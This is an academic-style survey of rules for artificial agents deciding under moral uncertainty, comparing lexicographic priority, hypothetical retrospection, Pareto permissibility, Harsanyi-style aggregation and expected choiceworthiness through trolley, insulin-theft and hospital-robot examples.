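A lexicographic rule ranks the theories by priority. It keeps only the policies that are best by the first theory, uses the second theory to break any ties, and so on. If deontology comes first, the agent does nothing and the trolley hits ten people, whereas if utilitarianism comes first, the agent pushes the man. Switch is not chosen under either order because it is not best by either theory.

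Lexicographic priority needs no credences or exchange rates, but it uses the lower theory only to break ties. Ties are rare when the higher theory scores policies on a fine scale and common when it only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, so the rule is much more plausible when the higher theory is of the second kind.

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes a case like this among its 98 simulated dilemmas. The agent can push one person to stop a trolley, divert it towards three people, or let it hit five. The top norm forbids harming someone by pushing them, and the lower norm is to minimise deaths. Diverting the trolley and doing nothing both fully satisfy the top norm, so the agent should divert it because fewer people die. The double trolley case would be resolved the same way if the deontologist objected only to pushing.

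To give learning agents a single score, Rosen and colleagues imitate strict priority with a weighted sum, using a weight of 200 for the top norm and 1 for the lower one. This works as long as differences of less than 0.01 on the top norm don't matter. But a policy with a 0.004 chance of a harmful push loses only 0.8 on the top norm after weighting, and could gain up to 1 on the lower norm. Because the weights set an exchange rate between the norms, the weighted sum would favour this policy if the gain exceeded 0.8, while a strict ranking would not.

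Learning agents may also fail to follow a ranking they are given. On this dilemma, an agent trained with the moral cost subtracted from its reward scored 0.93 out of 1. A standard method for learning under constraints scored 0.35, worse than the 0.47 for acting at random. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict order can't represent a dilemma between norms of equal force.

### Hypothetical retrospection

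Kolker and colleagues allow theories to share a rank, and use a different method to settle conflicts between equals. It comes from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who proposed judging a decision by imagining how it would look afterwards, in each way that things might turn out. Their planner works as follows:

1. Find the deterministic policies that no other policy dominates, ignoring the ranking of the theories.
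2. List every course of events that could follow from each policy, with its probability.
3. For each course of events and each theory, ask whether someone looking back could fairly object that another policy would have been better.
4. Add up the probabilities of the courses of events that are open to objection, counting one twice if two theories object. The total is the policy's non-acceptability.
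5. Choose the policy with the lowest total.

An objection is fair only if the other policy could have led to an outcome the theory ranks higher and the theory also ranked that policy higher in advance. The second condition rules out objections based only on hindsight. In Kolker and colleagues' example, a company can make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 percent chance of saving lives. If the research fails, nobody can fairly object, because the research was the better bet. An objection also fails if a higher-ranked theory favours the chosen policy.

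In the small insulin case, one theory scores each death at −10 and the other forbids any chance of theft. Because the ban is absolute, waiting an hour and then stealing violates it as much as stealing at once does. It also has a worse expected score, −8 against −5, so stealing at once dominates it and two policies remain.

| Policy | What happens | Probability | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
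| Never steal | Hal lives | 0.16 | Nobody |
| Never steal | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Utilitarian |
| Never steal | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Utilitarian |
| Steal at once | Both live | 0.60 | Opponent of theft |
| Steal at once | One dies | 0.30 | Opponent of theft |
| Steal at once | Both die | 0.10 | Opponent of theft |

Never stealing has a non-acceptability of 0.84 and stealing has 1.0, so Hal should wait, even though he will probably die.

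The main experiment uses a longer version. Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, and each step lasts ten minutes. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance once she has lost hers. Hal has a 0.2 chance of being caught on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. Kolker and colleagues split utilitarianism into two theories, one counting only Hal's welfare and the other only Carla's.

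| Theories, in order of priority | Choice | Hal's score | Carla's score | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla, then Hal | Wait | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal, then Carla | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on theft, all equal | Steal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on uncompensated theft, then Carla | Steal and leave the larger sum | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

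Each run found eight undominated policies and took less than 60 milliseconds. In two further runs, Hal had to try for the insulin within a limited budget, and the planner chose the policy that was best for Carla. That policy's non-acceptability was 0 even with the ban on theft, presumably because every policy within the budget involved a chance of theft.

It is surprising that the ban stops Hal from stealing in the small case but not in the longer one. Adding it raises non-acceptability by only 0.128. That is exactly the chance that Hal survives two steps and is not caught, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, which suggests that the objection applied only when he lived long enough to commit the theft. If so, the theft was easier to justify because Hal would probably die before managing it. A theory that condemns any chance of theft should object just as strongly in both cases. (The 0.147 in the last row equals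 0.109 plus 0.3 × 0.128, where 0.3 is the chance that the money does not cover Carla's loss. Equal ranks would give that total, so the published ranking for this run may be a misprint.)

The method is also hard to scale up because the number of possible courses of events can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend the planner only for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. They can't save time by keeping only the policies that some weighted sum selects, because the policy with the lowest non-acceptability may not be among them.

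### How much weight each theory gets

Counting objections doesn't require a common unit. Scoring each death at −10,000 instead of −10 would leave the totals in the small case at 0.84 and 1.0. But the size of a real loss doesn't affect the totals either. If a thousand people would die along with Hal unless he stole the insulin, never stealing would still have a non-acceptability of 0.84, and the planner would still recommend it.

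The count treats every theory's objection as equal, so the result depends on how designers divide up the theories. If they include two versions of utilitarianism that agree about Hal, never stealing gets 1.68 and stealing gets 1.0, so Hal should steal. Weighting each objection by the agent's credence in the theory would solve this problem, because splitting a theory would also split its credence. With a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, never stealing would get 0.504 and stealing 0.4, so Hal should still steal. Kolker and colleagues use priority ranks instead of credences, so their planner can't make this adjustment.

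Read literally, their printed formula also makes the totals depend on how detailed the description of events is. It counts a separate objection for every course of events that compares favourably, so stealing would score 3.0, because never stealing can turn out in three ways. Their worked example avoids this by counting each theory once.

In the double trolley case, where every outcome is certain, Push and Nothing each face an objection from one theory. Switch, the compromise, faces objections from two and comes last. With certain outcomes and equal ranks, the method counts, for each policy, the theories that rank a different policy first, which makes it a plurality vote among theories. Here the vote is a tie between Push and Nothing.

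### Is every undominated policy permissible?

Perhaps no further rule is needed, and the agent may choose any undominated policy. People often make choices like this without doing anything wrong. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of choosing between becoming a lawyer, which pays better, and a poet, which is more fulfilling. Either career seems reasonable for someone who has no precise way of trading off money against fulfilment.

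The two careers are not exactly equal in value, because a small pay rise for lawyers would not settle the choice. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes this lack of preference as insensitive to mild sweetening. The same is true of Push and Nothing if dominance is the only standard. Moving one person off the main track improves Nothing from (−10, 0) to (−9, 0), but it is still better than Push under only one of the two theories.

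One objection is that this view is too permissive, because it allows the agent to push the man even if its credence in utilitarianism is only 0.001. A deeper problem is that a series of permitted choices can add up to a result that is worse by every theory than an available alternative. Suppose a robot faces the double trolley case twice, pushes the man the first time and does nothing the second. Its total is (−11, −4). Throwing the switch both times would have given (−4, −2), which is better by both theories.

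The same thing can happen within a single case. Hal may wait for the first hour, because never stealing is undominated. If he is still alive after that hour, he may steal, because stealing and waiting again are both undominated from that point on. But stealing at once dominates the policy he has then followed, which is to wait and then steal.

Defenders can reply that the agent should take its earlier choices into account, and choose an option only if the combination of that option and what it has already done is undominated. A robot that has pushed the man once may push again or throw the switch next time, but may not do nothing. Hal may wait only if he then keeps to his decision not to steal. A planner that chooses a complete policy from the Pareto set at the start, and follows it, meets this requirement automatically.

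A drawback is that permissions now depend on the past. After an hour of waiting, Hal faces the same dangers as someone who has just lost their insulin with an hour to go, yet that person may steal and Hal may not. It also seems strange to tell a robot that it must intervene today because it pushed someone last week. A fleet of robots would also have to track one another's choices, since half of them pushing and half doing nothing leads to the same dominated total. For a machine, this is more a practical burden than a decisive objection. Francis and Gustafsson also note that arguments from sure losses need more assumptions to condemn incomplete preferences than to condemn cyclic ones.

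### Opaque sweetening

Hare's best-known puzzle concerns a single choice under uncertainty. In a trolley version, the agent chooses between two gambles on the same fair coin:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Push (−1, −4) | Nothing (−10, 0) |
| Sweetened | Nothing, with one person fewer on the track (−9, 0) | Push, with a milder injury (−1, −3.5) |

Both gambles give an even chance of pushing and of doing nothing, but the sweetened gamble offers a better version of each, which seems a good reason to take it. However the coin lands, though, the sweetened outcome does not dominate the plain one. The agent knows in advance that it will not prefer the sweetened outcome once it sees the coin, and this seems to make the plain gamble permissible.

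*Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) argues for taking the sweetened gamble, and so do Francis and Gustafsson. They reject the idea that people may always adopt the attitudes they would have with full information. Someone offered a bet on heads and a bet on tails knows that, with full information, they would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational to bet. Francis and Gustafsson also look at the separate reasons behind the preferences. If the gambles are between careers as a lawyer and a poet, and the sweetened gamble adds a dollar of salary, both gambles offer the same prospects of fulfilment and the sweetened one offers more money.

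This argument is even stronger for moral uncertainty. The plain gamble has the value vector (−5.5, −2) and the sweetened one has (−5, −1.75), so both theories favour the sweetened gamble before the coin lands. A planner that compares expected scores would remove the plain gamble from the Pareto set. The claim that any undominated option is permissible should therefore apply to whole policies judged in advance, rather than to outcomes compared one state of the world at a time. However, *Hard Choices Made Harder* builds on Hare's puzzle to show that no decision theory for such agents can satisfy all of a few conditions that are each plausible.

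Hare's own proposal, prospectism, considers every coherent way to fill in the agent's missing preferences. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected value under at least one of these completions. The sweetened gamble beats the plain one under all of them, so the agent must take it. If each completion is a weighted sum of the theories' scores, prospectism permits exactly the policies that score highest under some weighting. It therefore rules out undominated policies in a dent, such as the replacement for Switch at (−2, −3.8).

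Peterson (2015), in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*, objects that prospectism permits a series of choices that leads to a sure loss. The robot that pushes once and then does nothing is an example, because Push is best under some weights and Nothing is best under others. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) proposes a refinement that uses the whole set of completions and is immune to Peterson's argument. More simply, the agent could choose one completion at the start and keep it, but it would then be maximising a single weighted sum.

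## Does respecting unanimity among theories force a weighted sum?

Almost every method described so far avoids dominated options, and Jane's choice between foie gras and risotto shows why. The risotto is better if animals matter morally and just as good if they don't. Jane therefore loses nothing on either view by ordering it, however unlikely she thinks it is that animals matter and however the two views' units compare. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to a similar intuition, that there is something wrong with choosing an option that every credible theory forbids when they all permit another.

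A rule against choosing dominated options, which we can call moral dominance, settles few cases by itself. If Jane liked the foie gras slightly more, and the view on which animals don't matter counted her pleasure, neither dish would dominate the other. But respecting unanimity has much stronger consequences when the agent must also rank gambles consistently.

### Harsanyi's theorem with theories in place of people

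In 1955, John Harsanyi derived a form of utilitarianism from expected utility theory, impartiality, and the principle that an option is better overall if it is better for each person, taking uncertainty into account. We can put ethical theories in the place of people and drop impartiality. The premises are then:

- Each theory ranks lotteries by their expected score on its own interval scale.
- The agent's overall ranking also orders lotteries by the expected value of some score, U.
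- If every theory ranks two lotteries as equal, so does the overall ranking. If one lottery dominates another, the overall ranking places it higher.

It follows that, for every lottery p,

U(p) = w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + … + wₙVₙ(p) + c,

where Vᵢ(p) is theory i's expected score for p, the weights wᵢ are positive, and c is a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, as *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out, but later authors proved the result in several other ways. One proof runs roughly as follows:

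1. If two lotteries have the same value vector, every theory ranks them as equal, so they have the same U. This means that U depends only on the value vector.
2. A coin flip between two lotteries has a value vector halfway between theirs. Its U is also halfway between theirs, because U is an expected score. The same holds for any other odds.
3. U is therefore a function of the value vector that preserves averages. On a convex set, the only such functions are weighted sums plus a constant.
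4. Raising one theory's score while holding the others fixed produces a dominating lottery, which must have a higher U. So the weights are positive.

In the double trolley case, suppose the agent could also break into a signal box and ring a bell, so that four of the ten people escape. If this scores (−6, −0.5), it has the same value vector as a coin flip between Switch and Nothing. Both theories then rank the bell and the coin flip equally, so the bell's overall score must be halfway between those of Switch and Nothing. An agent that preferred the bell because it dislikes leaving moral choices to chance would depart from what both theories imply.

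Respecting unanimity doesn't by itself force a weighted sum. In the altered trolley case, where (−2, −3.8) replaces Switch, the Tchebycheff rule with equal weights prefers the replacement to both Push and Nothing. As unanimity requires, it also prefers a lottery with an 8/9 chance of Push and a 1/9 chance of Nothing to the replacement. No ranking by expected score can have all these preferences, because the lottery's score would be an average of the scores for Push and Nothing, which are both lower than the replacement's. The Tchebycheff rule therefore respects unanimity here but breaks the requirement on how the overall ranking treats lotteries.

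### Riedener's axioms

In *Uncertain Values*, Riedener (2021) develops a similar argument for uncertainty about axiologies, which are theories about which outcomes are better than others. Riedener's overall ranking covers prospects that assign a probability to each combination of a theory and an outcome. For example, a demon who knows the true axiology might build a button that helps an animal if one theory is true and a person if another is.

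Riedener assumes that each axiology satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the overall ranking does too:

- **Transitivity:** If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Completeness:** For any A and B, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Independence:** If A is better than B, then a chance of A with C otherwise is better than the same chance of B with C otherwise.
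- **Continuity:** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The unanimity condition applies only to prospects that give each theory the same probability. Together, these assumptions imply that a single set of numbers, one for each theory and outcome, represents every axiology and the overall ranking. The overall ranking then orders prospects by the expected value of these numbers.

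Treating the numbers as amounts of moral value requires a further step. Riedener defines a difference on one theory as equal to a difference on another when the two count equally in the overall ranking. Most of the conclusion follows from the axioms, so this definition does not simply assume it. The definition only rules out giving a theory constant extra weight beyond its probability. But it gives little help to designers who want an exchange rate to work out the overall ranking, because they would need the ranking first.

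### What the weights leave open

The theorem shows that weights exist but not what they are. Harsanyi could use impartiality between people to argue for equal weights, but an agent has no reason to be impartial between a theory it finds plausible and one it finds far-fetched. On the expected-value interpretation, each weight is the agent's credence in the theory multiplied by the factor that converts the theory's units to a common scale.

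We can infer from an agent's choices only the product of its credence in a theory and the value it gives that theory's unit. Suppose two agents face the double trolley case. The first has credences of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology, and counts a deontological unit as equal to one person harmed. The second has credences of 0.9 and 0.1, and counts a deontological unit as equal to six people harmed. Multiplying gives utilitarian and deontological weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the first agent, and 0.9 and 0.6 for the second. Both pairs have a ratio of 3 to 2, so the agents rank every lottery the same way.

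Watching the agents change their minds wouldn't help either. If both hear an argument that doubles the odds of deontology, the ratio becomes 3 to 4 for each of them. Riedener's framework can separate credence from exchange rate because it also compares prospects in which the theories have different probabilities. But as Riedener acknowledges, nobody faces a choice between such prospects, because an agent cannot choose how likely a theory is to be true. An observer would have to ask the agents for their credences or for their judgements about these hypothetical comparisons.

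### Theories that don't fit

A theory that gives one value absolute priority over another violates Continuity, and a theory on which some goods are incomparable violates Completeness. An agent who is certain of such a theory should presumably follow it, so the agent's overall ranking would violate the same axiom. Riedener accepts this and limits the argument to theories that satisfy the axioms, which excludes deontological theories with absolute prohibitions.

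The theorem also requires all the rankings to use the same probabilities for factual questions, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. Riedener gives an example of how agreement can mislead when the probabilities differ. Felix is certain it will rain tomorrow, Mariane is certain it will snow, and each bets £100 on being right. Both expect to gain, but only because they disagree about the weather. Such differences are less of a problem for ethical theories, because the agent can apply its own factual beliefs to all of them. They are more serious for reward functions learned from different people, whose judgements may reflect different beliefs about what will happen.

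Choosing a policy is also harder if the theories discount the future at different rates, because their relative weights in a weighted sum of their totals then change over time. Suppose one theory doesn't discount at all, and another multiplies later scores by 0.9 for each step of delay. After ten steps, the discounting theory's relative weight falls to about 35% of its original value. The agent therefore needs a reward that depends on how much time has passed as well as on the current state and action.

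*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking nearly respects unanimity, its score is still approximately a weighted sum.

### Should the overall ranking be complete and independent?

Independence rules out some ways of being cautious about which theory is true. In an example from Riedener, two theories are equally probable. One option scores 0 on the first theory and 31 on the second, and another scores 30 and 0. A risk-averse agent might take the square root of each theory's expected score before averaging, which gives 2.78 for the first option and 2.74 for the second. A coin flip between the options has expected scores of 15 and 15.5, which gives 3.90. The agent therefore prefers the coin flip to both options, although Independence implies that a coin flip between two options can't be better than both.

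In 1967, Peter Diamond raised a similar objection to Harsanyi's original theorem. If only one of two people can receive something, tossing a coin may be fairer than simply giving it to one of them. But a theory has no claim to fair treatment, so fairness is a weak reason for an uncertain agent to randomise. The objection is stronger if the weights represent groups of people who hold different views.

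Unanimity is more controversial for people than for theories. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve imagine a choice between giving two people 20 units of well-being each and holding a lottery that gives one of them 31 and the other 10. The lottery gives each person a higher expected well-being, 20.5, but an egalitarian may reject it because it is certain to produce inequality. Riedener finds no convincing parallel for theories. Caution about the final scores could lead an agent to reject what every theory recommends. But the same caution could lead an agent that is certain of one theory to take a guaranteed 20, even when that theory ranks an even chance of 10 or 31 higher.

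Completeness is the axiom Riedener finds least plausible. It requires the agent to settle every trade-off between, say, beauty on one theory and well-being on another. An agent that can make only rough comparisons has a range of possible weightings, and can rank one option above another when the first scores higher under all of them. If the agent can't compare the theories at all, every weighting remains possible. One option is then better than another only if it dominates the other, which leaves the agent with the Pareto set.

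A rough comparison can be enough to choose from that set. In the double trolley case, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, Switch has the highest weighted sum if a deontological unit is worth anything between half a person harmed and twelve people harmed. The agent needs a more precise exchange rate only if it thinks the true rate might lie outside this range.

### Nissan-Rozen's argument against moral hedging

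Moral hedging means accepting a worse option by one theory's standard to avoid a serious wrong by another's. An agent with most of its credence in utilitarianism hedges if it throws the switch instead of pushing the man. *Against Moral Hedging* (Nissan-Rozen 2015) offers a counterexample to maximising expected moral value and to a larger family of rules for moral uncertainty. The argument concerns agents who are uncertain about both the facts and morality, including how risk-averse they morally ought to be. It relies on a principle called Standard Dominance. Nissan-Rozen argues that these rules fail because they depend on comparisons of value between theories, which are not meaningful.

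Uncertainty about risk makes these comparisons difficult. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and can either save 20 people for certain or take an even chance of saving 50 or nobody. One theory ranks options by the expected number of lives saved and favors the gamble by 25 to 20. The other ranks them by the expected square root of the number saved and favors the certain option by about 4.5 to 3.5. If we match the theories' scales at zero lives and one life, the gamble wins, because the risk-neutral theory favors it by 5 units and the risk-averse theory favors the certain option by only about 0.9. If we match them at zero lives and 50 lives, the certain option wins, because the risk-averse theory then favors it by about 6.6 units. Both theories imply that saving more people is always better, but that agreement doesn't determine where to match the scales.

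MacAskill and colleagues reply that someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously, and is unsure how risk-averse to be, shouldn't find Standard Dominance plausible, and that the argument fails without this principle. This is a reasonable answer to the counterexample, but it doesn't show that the theories have a common scale. Someone who agrees with Nissan-Rozen that comparisons between theories are meaningless can still accept unanimity, but should reject Completeness for the overall ranking, because any complete ranking that satisfies the other premises implies trade-offs between theories.

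### Credences that change with the action

The theorem assumes that the agent uses the same weights for every option. Szabo and Modgil drop this assumption in their hospital case, where they reduce the robot's credence in a theory for any action the theory evaluates unreliably. One method multiplies the credence by a reliability score between 0 and 1, then rescales the credences for that action to sum to 1.

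In one version of the case, the robot has a credence of 0.6 in act utilitarianism and 0.4 in two-level utilitarianism. Act utilitarianism judges each act by its consequences, while the two-level theory follows moral rules where they apply and calculates consequences where they don't. The two-level theory's rule in favour of saving lives covers the patient, so its evaluation of the patient's room has a reliability of 1. No rule covers the insulin. The other three evaluations depend on difficult calculations and have a reliability of 0.1.

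For the insulin room, both credences shrink by the same factor, so they return to 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling. For the patient's room, they become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to about 0.13 and 0.87.

| Theory | Insulin room: credence | Insulin room: score | Patient's room: credence | Patient's room: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
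| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes to the patient, even though both theories rank the insulin room higher. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does. If the robot used the same credences for both rooms, the insulin room would always score exactly 1 higher.

Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of rules. The two-level theory's score for the patient's room, 3, is higher than act utilitarianism's score for the insulin room, 1. If the robot relies almost entirely on the two-level theory when judging the patient's room, and almost entirely on act utilitarianism when judging the insulin room, it chooses the patient's room. The violation is possible whenever the rule responds to credences in this way and the method for adjusting them can produce the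 required values. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the first condition. Multiplying each credence by its reliability meets the second, as does capping each credence at its reliability before rescaling.

They don't see the violation as a problem and compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a higher admission rate than men in each department but a lower rate overall, because more of them applied to departments that admitted few people. The insulin room is similar because it scores higher on both theories, but more of its weight falls on the theory with low scores.

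The analogy explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the robot's choice. Men and women applied to different departments, whereas the robot's choice of room has no effect on which ethical theory is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle that if an agent can't influence whether something is the case, and ought to choose the same option either way, then the agent ought to choose that option. Both theories favour the insulin room, so by this principle the robot should go there if it takes their scores as given.

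The result also depends on the zero points of the scales. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, they become 1 and 0, which represent the theory equally well on an interval scale. The insulin room's total is then 1 and the patient's room's total is 0, so the ranking reverses. This can't happen when the credences are the same for both options, because subtracting a constant from a theory's scores then lowers both totals equally.

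Szabo and Modgil are right that the robot shouldn't rely on a poor prediction, but it can correct the scores instead of the credences. Suppose act utilitarianism gives saving the insulin a score of 1 if the blockade continues and −1 if it ends, and the robot thinks there is a 0.4 chance that it will continue. The expected score for the insulin room is then −0.2, below the patient's room's score of 0. The same correction lowers the two-level theory's score for the insulin room from 4 to 2.8, below the patient's room's score of 3. Both theories now favour saving the patient, so the robot can do so without overriding their unanimous ranking.

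## Should an agent follow its likeliest theory or maximise expected choiceworthiness?

Suppose the two theories in the double trolley case share a scale, with one deontological unit counting as much as one person harmed. The agent still needs a rule for combining the theories' scores with its credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Philosophers have mostly debated three such rules.

| Rule | Push | Switch | Nothing | Choice |
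|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the theory with most credence (utilitarian score) | −1 | −2 | −10 | Push |
| Choose the option most likely to be right (probability) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Push |
| Maximise expected choiceworthiness (weighted average) | −2.2 | −1.6 | −6 | Switch |

The first two rules agree here, but they would disagree if the agent had a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in each of two deontological theories that rank Nothing first. Its most credible theory would then favour Push, but Nothing would be right with probability 0.6.

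### Following the most credible theory

The first rule, called My Favourite Theory, does not require a way to convert one theory's values into another's. Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, argued that ethical frameworks differ too fundamentally for anyone to compare how strongly they support or oppose an act, and that an agent should therefore act on the most defensible one. If the theories do share a scale, this argument no longer applies, and the rule has little in its favour except simplicity.

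Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a more careful version in 2014. One difficulty was how to handle ties. MacAskill and colleagues imagine John, who is split evenly between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. If he may act on either, he is free to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday. Gustafsson and Torpman therefore bar agents from acting on the tied theory they violated most recently. They also let less credible theories decide when the favourite theory permits every option, so someone who thinks animals probably don't matter should still order Jane's risotto.

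These repairs don't settle how to count theories. Suppose the agent learns that its 0.6 credence in utilitarianism covers two versions, which disagree only about cases the agent will hardly ever face, and it gives 0.3 to each. Deontology is now its most credible theory at 0.4, so the agent does nothing and the trolley hits ten people, although it has learned nothing relevant to trolleys. Gustafsson and Torpman would treat the two versions as one theory only if the agent were certain never to face a case where the versions prescribe different acts.

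That test divides theories very finely. MacAskill and colleagues describe Tracy, who has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.98 in prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Tracy isn't sure how much more they matter, so she divides the 0.98 among 98 versions of prioritarianism, at 0.01 each. All 98 favour the more equal distribution in the case before her, yet under the rule she must follow utilitarianism.

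In unpublished work, Gustafsson suggested grouping the theories whose scores are comparable and maximising expected choiceworthiness within the most credible group. If all the theories share a scale, there is only one group, and the proposal is equivalent to maximising expected choiceworthiness across all of them. Gustafsson (2022) has since given up My Favourite Theory because of the sequences of choices it can recommend.

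### Choosing the option most likely to be right

Under the second rule, My Favourite Option, an agent adds up the credences of the theories that permit each option and chooses the option with the highest total. Splitting utilitarianism in two does not change the result. Under this rule, Tracy should choose the equal distribution, which is right with probability 0.98.

But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the result depends on how finely we divide the options. Suppose half of the agent's utilitarian credence favours pushing the man so that he breaks an arm, and the other half favours pushing him so that he breaks a leg. If these are separate options, each has a 0.3 probability of being right, and the option Nothing wins with 0.4. If both count as Push, Push wins with 0.6.

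The rule can also lead an agent in circles. Take three equally credible theories with these rankings:

- Push, Switch, Nothing
- Switch, Nothing, Push
- Nothing, Push, Switch

When only two options are available, the agent chooses Push over Switch, Switch over Nothing, and Nothing over Push, and each choice has a 2/3 probability of being right. If it started with Nothing, it would accept a small loss to change to Switch, another to change to Push, and a third to change back to Nothing. It would then have the option it started with but be worse off according to every theory.

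My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both ignore how much is at stake. If the deontological score for Push were −400 instead of −4, both would still choose Push. They also can't choose Switch, because neither moral theory ranks it first. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Susan, who thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees matters and that it doesn't. Option A is right if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. B looks like the sensible choice, although Susan is certain that it is wrong. Jacob Ross had framed the problem as deciding which theory to accept, meaning which theory's recommendations to follow. No theory that Susan finds credible recommends B, so this can't be the right way to frame the problem.

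### Treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty

The third rule scores a policy π by

EC(π) = p₁V₁(π) + p₂V₂(π) + … + pₙVₙ(π),

where pᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i. This is the planner's weighted sum with credences as the weights. It doesn't always favour compromise, since the agent should push if its credence in utilitarianism is above 3/4.

The main argument for the rule is that it handles moral uncertainty as we already handle uncertainty about facts. In an example by Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, can treat John's minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it and the other will kill him, but Jill can't tell which. The Stanford Encyclopedia scores a cure at 100, relief at 90 and death at −100, so B and C each have an expected score of 0 and A has 90. Jill ought to prescribe A, even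 though she knows it isn't the best drug. Switch is like drug A, since the agent is certain that some other option is better but doesn't know which.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should normally act on uncertainty in the same way whatever it is about. We use the same decision theory whether or not a question is about biology, and they see no reason to make an exception for morality. This holds even if moral truths are necessary and so have no real chance of being otherwise. The value of the thousandth digit of π is also a necessary truth, but a person who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7.

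They also describe Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat persons but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't say whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which capacities make something a person. If moral and factual uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might need to find out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat chicken, which seems absurd.

The analogy more clearly supports taking stakes into account than taking a plain average. Baker (2024) explains in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that orthodox expected utility theory allows someone to prefer $49 for certain to a coin toss for $100, because utility can reflect aversion to risk as well as the value of the money. An agent might be risk-averse about choiceworthiness in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues are open to this, and claim only that the right attitude to risk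 is the same for moral questions as for factual ones.

### Does the rule demand too much?

Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give a large part of their income to the very poor, and that not giving is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Most people who reject this argument should still give it some credence, and everyone agrees that giving is permissible. Giving therefore seems to dominate keeping the money, however small that credence is. Critics conclude that a rule with this result demands too much.

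MacAskill and colleagues reply that a theory's demands are already a reason to have less credence in it, so using them against the decision rule as well would count them twice. They also deny that giving dominates, because if Singer is mistaken, people may have good reason to spend the money on themselves and their families, which would make giving slightly worse.

The answer then depends on the credence in Singer's view and on how much is at stake if it is right or wrong. They use an estimate that saving a child costs about $3,200, and they think it would be wrong to refuse to pay that much to remove a one-in-ten risk of a child drowning. This suggests that the advantage of giving if Singer is right is at least ten times the advantage of keeping the money if he is wrong. At a ratio of ten, giving has the higher expected choiceworthiness when the credence in Singer's view is above 1/11. They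 are much less sure about paying to remove a one-in-a-hundred risk, which would imply a ratio of 100 and a threshold of 1/101.

A tiny credence in Singer's view isn't enough to require a donation, but maximising expected choiceworthiness can still require a lot. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in the view should give the first $3,200, and the calculation for the second $3,200 is almost the same.

Another objection is that a rule that always picks the highest-scoring act seems to make supererogatory acts compulsory. These acts, such as giving a kidney to a stranger, are good but go beyond what morality requires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this depends on why the act is optional. If donating is more praiseworthy or generous but no more choiceworthy overall, donating and refusing score equally and the rule allows either. The difficulty arises if there is more reason to donate but refusing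 is still permissible. They would then score donating higher and leave permissibility to a separate theory, which they don't supply.

### When a tiny credence decides everything

A more serious problem is fanaticism, in which a theory with very little credence determines the decision because its stakes are so large. Suppose the agent gives a credence of 0.01 to an odd theory on which tampering with railway equipment is a terrible wrong and nothing else matters, and reduces its other credences in proportion.

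| Theory | Credence | Push | Switch | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.594 | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontological | 0.396 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Railway | 0.01 | 0 | −10,000 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −2.18 | −101.58 | −5.94 |

Switch drops from first place to last, and the agent pushes the man, although it is 99 percent sure that the railway theory is false. Even a credence of about 0.00006 in that theory would have been enough to put Push ahead.

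Infinite stakes are an even worse problem for maximising expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that slightly harms someone. He is 99 percent sure of utilitarianism and has 1 percent credence in a theory on which nothing can justify a lie. If lying has a choiceworthiness of minus infinity on that theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity. But Doug should also give some credence to a theory on which failing to save the ten is infinitely wrong. In real decisions, every option will be infinitely wrong on some credible theory and infinitely right on another, so the averages are undefined and the rule gives no recommendation.

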